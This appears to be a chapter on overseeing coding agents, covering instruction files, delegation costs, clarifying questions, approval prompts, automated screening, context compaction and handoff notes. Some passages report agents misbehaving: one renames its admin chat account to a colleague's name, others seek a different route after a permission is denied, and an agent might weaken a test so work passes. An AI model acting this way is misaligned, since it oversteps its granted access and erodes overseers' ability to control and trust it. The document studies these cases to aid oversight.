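Most teams seem to neglect these files. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had not changed since a developer first added them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that teams not assume a standing file helps, and that they maintain any file they keep as carefully as other configuration. Advice about the form of the file has weaker support. According to *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, nobody had yet tested the common recommendations on length and placement in a controlled comparison, changing one feature at a time.

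### Rules that software can enforce

Even a correct and current rule may have no effect. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared instruction files with 6,541 code changes by agents in 268 repositories, using scripts to check the rules whose effects are visible in the changed files. Agents complied more often than not, but they followed most rules either consistently or almost never. An average compliance rate would hide this split. A developer who sees an agent follow the naming rules cannot conclude that it also follows the testing rules.

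Software can enforce some rules, so the overseer does not have to rely on the model to follow them. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) presents a system that turns the lines of an instruction file into software checks. The file for Microsoft's code editor VS Code, for example, forbids the command "npm run compile". The system intercepts the command before it runs and returns an error message with the rule and the permitted alternative. It checks style rules by searching the code's structure, and it checks rules about which parts may depend on each other by mapping the dependencies.

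Other rules require judgement. The VS Code file also forbids one component from changing another's stored settings directly, and a program cannot always detect whether a line of code does that. ContextCov uses a model to check such rules and issues only a warning, because wrongly blocking an action would stop legitimate work. In tests on 300 tasks, agents complied with 88.3% of constraints under ContextCov, 67.0% with only the written instructions, and 50.3% when feedback came from a model's reflection on the work.

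The shop could enforce the delivery-charge rule with a test that fails whenever the service pays a refund without approval on an order with a cancelled item. The test would also catch later changes that break the rule, even if nobody mentions the rule in the brief. The developer should keep the test where the agent has no permission to edit it, since the agent could otherwise weaken the test to make it pass.

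### When delegation pays

All of this takes time, and participants in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study were unsure at what point the guidance an agent needs outweighs the benefit of using it. A simple rule makes the comparison explicit. Delegating saves time when

B + R + p × C < D,

where B is the time for the brief, R the time for the review, p the chance that the result fails, C the time to repair it, and D the time the overseer would need to do the task herself.

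Suppose the developer would need 90 minutes to do the task herself. If she delegates it, she spends 15 minutes on the brief and 20 on the review, and expects a 30% chance of a failure that takes 40 minutes to repair. The expected total is 15 + 20 + 0.3 × 40 = 47 minutes, so delegating saves her 43 minutes. If the task depends on more unwritten knowledge, the brief may take 45 minutes, the chance of failure may be 50% and a repair may take 50 minutes. The expected total is then 45 + 20 + 0.5 × 50 = 90 minutes, so delegating saves her no time.

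She rarely knows p, but she can work out how high it may be before delegation stops paying:

p < (D − B − R) / C.

In the harder case the limit is (90 − 65) / 50 = 50%, so she would lose time by delegating to a slightly worse agent. In the easier case it is (90 − 35) / 40, or 138%, so delegating would save her time even if every run needed a repair. She could count how many of her last 20 tasks needed a repair and compare that rough rate with the limit.

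The same arithmetic applies to time spent improving the brief. If a failure takes 40 minutes to repair, five more minutes of writing save time on average when they lower the chance of failure by more than 12.5 percentage points. A rule that applies to many tasks takes even less time per task. Ten minutes spent writing it into an instruction file come to 30 seconds per task over 20 tasks, plus the time to keep it up to date.

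The rule counts only failures she notices. A silent defect, an error in finished work that passes the visible checks, adds nothing to her repair time until someone discovers it. If the shop overpays $10 on each of 200 orders before then, it loses $2,000, which equals 1,200 minutes of the developer's time at $100 an hour. If delegating with a poor brief makes this defect 5 percentage points more likely than doing the work herself, the expected loss is another 60 minutes. That raises the total in the easier case from 47 to 107 minutes and makes delegation a bad choice. If ten more minutes on the brief cut the added chance to 1 percentage point, the total would fall to 57 + 12 = 69 minutes.

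## Deciding when the agent must stop and ask

The longest brief for the refund change requires the agent to stop to show its plan, and to stop again before making any change outside the billing service. Other questions that the developer did not foresee will come up during the run. Each time, the agent can act on its best guess or ask the developer and wait for her answer.

### Five ways to stop a run

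*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines a human checkpoint as a point where execution pauses to get permission, clarification or other input. An overseer can also stop a run at an unplanned moment. The table compares five kinds of stop by what each side learns.

| Kind of stop | Who starts it | What the overseer sees | What her reply tells the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | Agent | A gap in the task, sometimes with suggested answers | A missing fact or preference |
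| Plan sign-off | Agent, at a set point | The steps it intends to take | Whether the approach is right, and what to change |
| Approval of one action | Harness | Often a single command | Yes or no |
| Escalation | Agent or harness | A problem the agent cannot or may not solve | A decision, access to something, or an order to stop |
| Interruption | Overseer | Whatever she noticed in the trace | A correction the agent did not ask for |

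Approving single actions tends to give a reviewer the least information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and diffs give the most, but that most approval prompts in deployed products show one line with a raw command. Some show only a request to allow "this action". Even when a command is readable, its effect can be unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

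Actions that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) therefore distinguishes screens that show only the action from screens that also show the policy, the earlier actions and their combined consequence. In the refund case, an overseer judging each step separately would have no reason to object to reusing the old calculation or removing the approval step, but together the two cause the overpayment.

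An agent also learns little from a refusal without a reason. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, agents look for another way to proceed when someone denies a permission request. If a developer rejects a command because she objects to its purpose, she should say so, or the agent may pursue the same purpose with a different command.

### When a question is worth its cost

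The standard way to reason about this choice dates from 1999, when Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described an assistant for Microsoft Outlook called LookOut. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability p that she wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user, and picks the option with the highest average. For acting, the average is

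EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted),

and the averages for asking and for doing nothing have the same form.

The formula becomes simpler for an agent that has to do the task and has a best guess about what the overseer wants. Let a correct guess cost nothing, a wrong guess cost C, and a question cost k whether or not the guess was correct. Acting then has an average cost of (1 − p) × C and asking costs k, so the agent should ask when

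(1 − p) × C > k, or equivalently 1 − p > k / C.

If the developer loses 60 minutes to a wrong guess and 5 minutes to an interruption, the agent should ask whenever its guess has more than a 5/60 = 8.3% chance of being wrong. If she loses one minute to a wrong guess about a variable name, the threshold is 5/1 = 500%, so the agent should never ask about names.

Grouping questions lowers the threshold. Suppose she spends 4 of the 5 minutes leaving her other work and finding her place in it again, and 1 minute answering. Four questions asked together then take 4 + 4 × 1 = 8 minutes, or 2 minutes each, and the threshold falls to 2/60 = 3.3%. The agent can therefore raise smaller doubts if it collects them first. Meanwhile, it should do work that doesn't depend on the answers.

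How much a question disrupts the overseer also depends on what she is doing. Horvitz includes the user's attention in the utilities, since an unwanted action does more harm when she is concentrating on something else. LookOut also waited before it offered help, and waited longer after a long email. If the developer is in the middle of a difficult problem and a question would take 15 minutes of her time, the threshold rises to 25%, and it may be better to hold the question until she takes a break.

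The formula assumes that her answer corrects every wrong guess. If her answer corrects only half of them, as can easily happen when the question is vague, asking is worth half as much and the threshold doubles to 16.7%.

Sometimes the agent can also leave the work undone. Suppose it notices duplicated code next to the refund calculation, which nobody has asked it to clean up. The cleanup saves the developer 20 minutes if she wants it, but undoing it takes her 30 minutes if she doesn't. If answering a question takes her 2 minutes, the agent should leave the code alone when the chance that she wants the cleanup is below 10%, ask between 10% and 93%, and go ahead above that. If answering takes 5 minutes, it should ask only between 25% and 83%. Horvitz derives both thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, the other between asking and acting.

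*Act or Clarify?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to conversation between people. It predicts that people ask more clarifying questions when they are uncertain and when the available actions have poor expected results, and that uncertainty most affects how much they ask when mistakes would have serious consequences.

### When the agent is wrongly confident

LookOut's probabilities came from a text classifier that Horvitz had trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. An agent usually has only its own estimate, which tends to be too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues had agents estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.1's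 stated confidence exceeded its success rate on all five benchmarks. The average gap ranged from 24 to 66 percentage points, depending on the benchmark and method.

Suppose a wrong guess wastes 15 minutes and asking a question takes 5. The agent should then ask whenever its chance of guessing wrong is above 33%. An agent that estimates this chance at 23% would go ahead, even if the true figure is 78%. Both studies measured success at whole tasks rather than at guessing what the overseer wants, so they suggest that agents underestimate their chance of guessing wrong, but not by how much.

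A team could correct for overconfidence by comparing an agent's estimates with its results and lowering the threshold to match. This works only if the agent is less confident about the tasks it fails than about the ones it completes. Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, even though the agent knew less beforehand. The differences were not always significant. The estimates came closest to the true success rates when the researchers told the agent to look for bugs. An overseer could therefore ask the agent to estimate its chance of success before the run and to look for bugs in its work afterwards.

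Agents also fail to ask when a request is plainly ambiguous. *ClarEval* (2026) identifies three ways coding agents go wrong here. The agent may silently adopt a likely interpretation, which was the most common failure when it had only one turn. It may ask a question too general to help, such as whether the user can provide more details. Or it may invent a constraint, such as assuming the data is already sorted. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which ten models asked too few questions, especially later in the conversation, and in which agents made up missing details for a tool call instead of asking for them.

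One alternative is to find questions by running code. ClarifyGPT has a model write several programs for the same request and asks about where they behave differently. According to *CONTRA* (2026), this produces many unnecessary questions, while leaving the decision to the model misses necessary ones. CONTRA starts from a possible question, generates programs under its alternative answers, and keeps the question only if those programs behave differently. It would keep "Does a request on day 30 still count?" but drop "What should I call the new check?" With at most five questions per task, CONTRA balanced finding necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones better than the other methods compared, though the team that built it made the comparison.

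This approach would probably not have helped with the delivery charge. Programs written from the developer's original two sentences would all have reused the existing calculation, so their results would have matched. A rule about when to ask helps only if the agent has a doubt, or if someone can provoke one by varying the request.

### Actions that nobody can undo

The threshold k / C works reasonably well when C is repair time, but it fails for actions that nobody can reverse, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending an email to customers. The loss may be far larger than anyone estimated, and the threshold becomes too low for the agent's estimate to be useful. If the loss from the overpaid refunds is equivalent to 1,200 minutes, a 5-minute question is worthwhile when the chance of that loss is above about 0.4%. An agent whose estimates are wrong by tens of percentage points can't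 tell a 0.3% chance from a 0.5% chance.

A separate rule, which needs no estimate, is that the agent always stops before an irreversible action, however confident it is. This need not cause many interruptions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classifies only 0.8% of the actions in a large sample as irreversible.

Harnesses can save an agent's state and restore it later, but this does not reverse what the agent has done elsewhere. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for 81 turns. Restoring the agent's saved state would not have changed the account name back.

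Wang and colleagues judge that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of 95 failed runs. In most of the others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. The count is approximate because a language model made these judgements, reading each run once. Wang and colleagues also cite work showing that restored agents can repeat actions they have already carried out, including payments.

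In the refund case, the developer can reverse every edit to the code. Switching on the new rules is the irreversible step, because the shop would then have to ask customers for its $10 back. The agent can therefore edit and test freely but must stop before the change goes live. Horvitz similarly advises doing less, but doing it correctly, in uncertain cases. For example, when LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week.

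### How often people and agents stop a run

Anthropic's study uses data from late 2025 and early 2026 from two sources. In Claude Code, the company can follow a session from start to finish. It also took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who build their own agents on its models. For these, it can see each call with its context but can't link calls into sessions. To protect privacy, Claude classified the data and no person read it.

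Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without a person approving each action, in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn is a stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

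That is plausible, but other explanations also fit the data, some of which Anthropic raises. Claude Code required manual approval by default, so new users began with it regardless of preference, and someone who approves every step seldom needs to interrupt. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The figures include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from others from the start. An interruption also doesn't show that the user was watching closely, because she may have stopped the agent only when it got stuck.

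The reasons for interrupting support both interpretations. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17%. A well-chosen question from the agent might have prevented some of the interruptions in the first group.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases), followed by gathering test results or diagnostic information (21%). It stopped to clarify a vague request in 13% of cases and to get approval for an action in 11%. Anthropic takes the increase in questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may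 stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The figures don't measure how often it failed to ask a necessary question.

Among customers' own agents, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Anthropic warns that software is unusually easy to test and review, so people may give up step-by-step approval more slowly in fields such as law or medicine. The company uses the study to argue against laws that require approval of every action, a position that remains in dispute.

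### What a high approval rate means

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic links these rates to approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention after many similar prompts.

The approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless. Suppose 20 of 1,000 prompted actions are dangerous. A careful reviewer who rejects all 20, along with 10 harmless ones, approves 97%. Someone who rejects 30 prompts at random also approves 97%, but on average catches fewer than one dangerous action. The support staff at the shop may pass nearly every refund unchanged and correct only the few with a cancelled item. A manager who looked only at their approval rate might conclude that their review was useless.

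To tell the two reviewers apart, someone has to know which actions were dangerous. Anthropic had a research vendor test this with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in an artificial environment. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

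This is much stronger evidence of careless approval than the 97%, although it comes from a company explaining why it was replacing manual approval as the default. The testers weren't risking their own projects, which may have made them less careful than developers at work. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, but even 17% is low, so fatigue can't be the only problem.

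In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do. Users who switched prompts off did so to avoid answering hundreds in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a tool that learns from past approvals may grant permissions the user never wanted to give.

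Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests. A rejected plan may only need a small change, so the gap does not measure how carefully users read. Still, a plan gives them something they can judge, and they see it before they have spent time on the result.

The asking rule can include how much the reviewer catches. An approval prompt saves time on average when

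b × c × L > t,

where b is the share of prompted actions that are dangerous, c the share of those that she stops, L the loss each would cause and t the time a prompt takes. If L is 60 minutes and t is 10 seconds, a reviewer who catches everything makes the prompt worthwhile when more than 0.28% of actions are dangerous. One who catches 13.6%, like the testers, makes it worthwhile only above 2%. If extra prompts also lower c, a harness that asks about every file search leaves its user less likely to notice the one command that matters.

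### Letting software screen the actions

An agent can ask less often in two main ways. The first is to work in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't reach anything valuable, so most actions there don't need approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. The second is automated screening, where another model checks actions before they run and blocks any that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. The agent then usually looks for a safer route, and a person hears about the blocked action only if that fails.

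In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic's screening blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. New users in the February data began by approving each action, but many new users now don't, because of this change. Anthropic says screening does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

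Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report a similar experience at Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents. Its screening model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. These are the company's own early figures, and they aren't directly comparable because the first covers reviewed actions, the second chats, and the third all actions at selected customers. They suggest that users face fewer interruptions, but they don't measure how many dangerous actions the screening lets through.

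Screening would not have caught the refund error, because the agent's edits matched the developer's request.

### Stopping after a fixed number of steps

Many organisations limit how far an agent can go alone. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had an agent in production or a pilot. Of the 60 who answered a question about how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the agent followed a sequence that people had set in advance. For example, one agent that prepares insurance approvals looks up the patient's coverage, reviews the medical need and then identifies risks.

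The teams said they set the limits because the problems are complex, agents plan unpredictably and long runs take time. Systems for outside customers also required a person's approval at critical steps. Respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks, and the data dates from April to November 2025. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed, and newer models may have led teams to allow longer runs since then.

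A step limit doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, so it also stops an agent that is confident but wrong. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the original error typically occurred 18% of the way through, or about step 6 of a 33-step run, but the failure became visible much later. A stop at step 10 would often come after the error but before most of its consequences. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. A person may catch the mistake at the stop if they read that evidence instead of just clicking "continue".

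But a step limit counts reading a file the same as making a payment. In the refund session, a ten-step limit would have stopped the agent near the end of a four-minute run, when most of its steps had been harmless reading and small edits. The developer would do better with two stops. The agent would first stop after reading the code, to present its questions and plan. It would then edit and test a copy of the service without approval, and stop again before the new rules go live.

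## Returning to a run: rebuilding context after an interruption

Suppose the developer approves the plan, spends 40 minutes on a separate login problem, and comes back to find the agent waiting for permission to go live. She may no longer remember why she wanted some orders held for approval. The agent may have lost the reason too, because its harness shortened the earlier part of the conversation to make room. The resumption cost is the time a person needs to get back into a task after leaving it, plus the errors they make in doing so.

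### How people lose and recover a goal

*Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) argues that goals fade and compete like any other memory, and that the most active goal at a given moment directs what a person does. Some psychologists had assumed that people keep their goals in a special store, so that a goal someone has set aside comes back by itself once the newer one is done. In Altmann and Trafton's account, the goal fades while the person works on something else, and she needs a cue to bring it back. The cue works only if it was in front of her when she left and is there again when she returns.

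Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, give a simple formula for the fading:

activation = ln(n / √T),

where n is the number of times she has called the goal to mind and T the time since it first entered her memory. If she thinks of the refund exception six times in 9 seconds, its activation is ln(6/3) = 0.69. After 27 seconds on the login problem it has fallen to ln(6/6) = 0. If she has thought of the login problem ten times in those 27 seconds, that goal stands at ln(10/5.2) = 0.65 and wins. The formula is meant for intervals of up to a few tens of seconds, so it illustrates the competition but can't predict what she remembers after 40 minutes.

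Trafton and colleagues also tested whether preparation helps. Seventeen people planned tank missions on a computer, and the software switched them to another task 30 times, for about 30 seconds each time. Eight of them got an 8-second warning, during which they could think but not act. In the first of three sessions, they made their first move after each interruption about 4 seconds sooner than the others. By the third session the difference had disappeared, because the people without a warning had improved with practice. The warning took longer than the time it saved, but the researchers expect that one or two seconds of preparation would work as well.

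Using simple puzzles, Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found a similar benefit from preparation. People in their study also had more trouble recalling their goal when the visual cues had changed during the break. In *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008), people took longer to resume after longer and more demanding interruptions, even though none lasted more than a minute.

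A scrolling trace removes the cues that proved useful in these experiments. The plan was on the developer's screen when she left, but when she returns the screen shows a list of passed tests. A harness could mark the line where she stopped reading and show it again when she comes back. She can also take a few seconds before leaving to type what she means to do next, such as "check cancelled items before going live".

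### Interrupted work in offices

In offices, the delays last minutes rather than the seconds measured in these experiments. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the windows, alerts and some keystrokes of 27 people at Microsoft for two weeks. When an email or chat alert drew people away, they took 8 to 10 minutes on average to return to any program they had left. They then took about another 16 minutes after an email, or 11 to 12 after a chat message, to resume what they had been doing. In 27% of cases, resuming took more than two hours.

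These averages overstate how long people need to refocus, because a few very long gaps raise them and people spent part of the time moving among other open programs. Iqbal and Horvitz also found that people returned sooner to windows that were more than 75% visible than to those less than 25% visible. The visible windows may have reminded people of the task, or people may have left them in view because they planned to return soon.

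In the earlier calculation of when an agent should ask a question, the person took 4 minutes to leave other work and find their place again. If this takes 11 minutes, a question takes 12 minutes including the answer, and the agent should ask only when its chance of guessing wrong is above 20%, up from 8.3%.

A better-known figure is the 23 minutes that people are said to need to regain focus after an interruption. The figure comes from Gloria Mark, a professor of informatics at the University of California, Irvine. In UC Irvine's *Neuroscientists say multitasking literally drains the energy reserves of your brain* (2016), she says that people typically take 23 minutes and 15 seconds to return to interrupted work, and that most do two other tasks first. The figure therefore includes time spent on those tasks and shouldn't be used as the time needed to refocus. NZ Skeptics' *23 Minutes to regain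 focus* (2023) adds that a study cited for the figure never mentions it. That study found that interrupted people finished faster than uninterrupted people and made no more mistakes, but the article doubts this result too.

Turning off alerts would only partly solve the problem, because people also interrupt themselves. Mark told Gallup that she once closed her door to spend three free hours on a paper but did small tasks the whole time.

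### How programmers resume

For *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analyzed nearly 10,000 recorded sessions of 85 programmers. They counted a new session after any break of at least 15 minutes and measured how long the programmer took to make the first edit. Programmers started editing within a minute in only 10% of sessions, and in about 30% they took more than half an hour.

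More detailed data from 12 of the programmers show that in most sessions they looked through other parts of the code before editing again, visiting seven places on average. They made their first change in the block of code they had last edited in only 17% of sessions, but in 35% of those sessions they made it within a minute. Parnin and Rugaber call their figures an upper bound, because someone who hasn't edited anything for half an hour may be planning a new task or looking for a bug.

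An overseer usually returns to make a decision, so the time to the first edit is only a rough guide to how long she takes to resume. After recalling where she was, she also has to find out what the agent changed in the code while she was away, a problem these programmers mostly did not have. Parnin and Rugaber suggest that programming tools highlight the changes since the last session, which would help her find what the agent changed.

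### What happens during compaction

The agent can lose context too. Compaction replaces its earlier working text with a shorter summary so that it can continue, and typically works like this:

1. The harness counts the tokens in the context after each step.
2. When the count nears a set limit, the harness selects the text to replace, usually everything except its standing instructions and the latest exchanges.
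3. A model summarises the selected text.
4. The harness puts together a new context from the standing instructions, the summary and the latest exchanges.
5. The agent carries on from there. At the next compaction, the model summarises the old summary along with everything since.

Some harnesses delete the oldest text instead of writing a summary. A four-minute session rarely needs either. But if the refund task grew to include the shop's emails and help pages, and the context reached 150,000 tokens, a 3,000-token summary would be 2% of that length.

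### What compression costs an agent

*What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (Liu, 2026) tested how agents behave after losing text. Each agent had 24 turns to complete ten tasks in an invented project, where a turn is one call to the model plus any tool results. Some tasks had to wait for another task or for a resource in use, and some failed several times before they succeeded. The agent had three tools for looking up information and one for carrying out a task, and it learned some rules only when an attempt failed. Liu ran ten versions of the project under each condition and counted completed tasks and lookups. The table shows results for the version with more hidden rules.

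| Model | What the agent kept | Tasks completed | Lookups per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | All of its earlier text | 83% | 22.2 |
| DeepSeek | The most recent fifth | 72% | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek | The most recent tenth | 66% | 63.2 |
| DeepSeek | A fifth, including a list of facts from the older text | 83% | 19.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | All of its earlier text | 80% | 21.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | The most recent fifth | 85% | 63.9 |

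GPT-5.5 completed about as many tasks when it kept only a fifth of its text, but it made three times as many lookups. Measuring only completed tasks would have missed these extra lookups, which add 43 steps to the trace an overseer has to read. Liu also tested a third model, Qwen, and an easier version of the project. When agents kept only a fifth of their text, lookups rose in all six combinations of model and version, and five of the increases were statistically significant. None of the changes in completion were significant, though ten runs per condition may be too few to detect a moderate loss. DeepSeek's fall to 66% was significant.

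The list of facts worked far better than deletion and took up no more space. In a separate test, Liu restored some of the facts DeepSeek had lost. Restoring facts it could have looked up again, such as which task depends on which, cut its tool calls from 72.9 to 35.8 per run and raised completion from 66% to 80%. Restoring facts it had learned only during the run, such as why an attempt had failed, left tool calls almost unchanged at 69.0 but raised completion to 78%. An agent that has lost facts of this second kind may do worse without making many more lookups, so an overseer is less likely to notice.

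False content in a summary can also do harm. When Liu removed the facts that DeepSeek could have looked up and inserted invented ones about nonexistent tasks, DeepSeek's lookups rose by 57%, to more than it made with no summary at all. GPT-5.5 did not react as strongly.

The project was artificial, and an ordinary program compiled the list of facts by copying what the agent had observed. A model-written summary may leave out more. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent can usually look again, deleting old text caused no extra lookups. But agents completed only about one task in ten with or without their full text, so this test provides little evidence about how deletion affects success.

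### How a summary can lose the refund exception

Suppose the developer started with her original two-sentence brief and remembered the delivery charge only when she read the plan. She typed, "Keep the approval step for orders with a cancelled item, because staff may have refunded the delivery charge by hand." The agent agreed and began with the refund period. By the time it finished, its context was full, and the harness replaced the conversation with this summary:

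> The user wants a 30-day refund period and wants refunds under $200 to be paid without approval. The 30-day period is in place and its tests pass. The next steps are to remove the approval step for refunds under $200, then update the emails and help pages.

The summary is accurate but leaves out the exception, so the agent will remove the approval step for all refunds under $200, and the service will pay $90 where it should pay $80. The agent won't find the exception in the project's files, because it appeared only in the developer's message. In Liu's project, an agent that forgot a rule could learn it again when an attempt failed, but here the billing service pays the $90 without any error.

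Keeping the exception would have taken fewer than 30 tokens. In Liu's experiment, the facts known only from the run took about 35 tokens and fit in even the shortest summary. A harness could therefore copy the overseer's constraints word for word into every summary. The developer can also save the exception in a file and tell the agent to read it before each change to the refund rules.

An agent may fail to use information even when it survives compaction. Liu cites *Lost in Compaction*, a study in which a keyword search found 82% to 93% of the facts in compacted text but the model recalled at most 7%. Keeping everything is no solution either. A participant in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study said that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent "starts doing random things" he had not asked for, which he blamed on too much context. The test described earlier, which fails when the service pays such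 a refund without approval, works whether or not the agent remembers the rule.

### Handoffs between hospital shifts

Hospitals face a similar problem at every shift change, when one doctor has to tell the next what matters about each patient in a few minutes. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), Starmer and colleagues tested a method called I-PASS with trainee doctors in the children's departments of nine hospitals. I-PASS is an acronym for the method's five parts, which the table applies to the refund case.

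| Part | At a shift change | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | How much damage a mistake could do |
| Patient summary | What has happened and what the plan is | The goal and the current state |
| Action list | What the next doctor has to do | The remaining steps |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | What might happen and how to respond | If an order has a cancelled item, hold the refund |
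| Synthesis by receiver | The next doctor repeats the main points and asks questions | Whoever takes over restates the task and its exceptions |

The researchers compared 10,740 hospital admissions from before and after the change. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100 admissions. Spoken handoffs took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

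Unpreventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the later patients were simply healthier. But the study had no comparison hospitals over the same period, so other improvements may have contributed. The doctors also received training, practised in role play and got feedback from observers, so the study supports the whole programme and can't show how much a five-part template would achieve on its own.

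The comparison with agents is weakest at the last part. If a doctor repeats something wrongly, the colleague who is leaving can correct it on the spot. After compaction, the agent has only the summary and can't tell from it what was left out. The developer has to make the corrections instead. She can ask the agent to list the exceptions it is working under, but she will notice errors or omissions only if she still remembers the exceptions or has them in writing. A doctor can also examine the patient, whereas inspecting the billing service would not reveal a delivery charge that staff refunded elsewhere.

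### A handoff note for the refund change

A handoff note is a short record of goal, state, decisions and open questions, written for whoever takes up the work next. That may be the developer after lunch, the same agent after compaction, or a different agent, since context can also get lost between agents. The agent in the refund case could write this one before it stops for permission to go live:

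> **Goal:** Customers can request a refund up to 30 days after delivery. The service pays refunds under $200 without approval, so that support staff have more time for difficult cases.<br>
> **Exception, in the developer's words:** "Keep the approval step for orders with a cancelled item, because staff may have refunded the delivery charge by hand."<br>
> **State:** Both changes and the exception work in the test copy, but nothing is live. The emails to customers still say 14 days.<br>
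> **Decisions and reasons:** The service checks for cancelled items before it looks at the amount, so that small refunds cannot skip the check.<br>
> **Rejected option:** The service could subtract the delivery charge automatically, but it cannot see whether staff refunded it, so some customers would get too little.<br>
> **Open question:** Does the 30-day period apply to orders delivered before the change goes live? The developer must decide this first.<br>
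> **Evidence:** [link to the diff] [link to the developer's message, 10:02] [link to the test of the $130 order, passed 10:31]. Nobody has tested a live payment.

The developer can read this note in under a minute. It includes the rejected option because a later agent might otherwise propose it as an improvement. The agent that wrote the note may be wrong about its own work, so she can use the links to check the exception against her original message and open the test to see whether it covers the right order.

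DeLine and Parnin (2010), in *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes in several media. But few enter small steps into a formal tool. In Parnin and Rugaber's usage data for November 2008, 11,206 people viewed a task list in their programming software and 22 created a subtask. An agent can record these steps with little effort from the developer, and session logs in ParallelPilot, Long and colleagues' dashboard, serve a related purpose. However, Parnin and Rugaber cite research in which written notes helped people recall a task but left them remembering less of its surrounding detail than mental notes did. This is another reason to link to the original message instead of only quoting it.

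### Correcting a run or starting again

When the developer returns, she may find that the agent has gone wrong. She can correct it and let it continue, or stop it and start again from a better brief. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, two of whom described correcting an agent during a run as inefficient and unreliable. One said that even with the right context, the agent "doesn't get back on track".

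Two reports are too few to show how often corrections fail. One plausible reason they might fail is that a correction adds one message to a context that may contain thousands of words based on the mistake, while starting again removes those words. Correcting can also take longer than it seems. Two participants felt they had to review all the code again after every fix in case the agent had changed something else.

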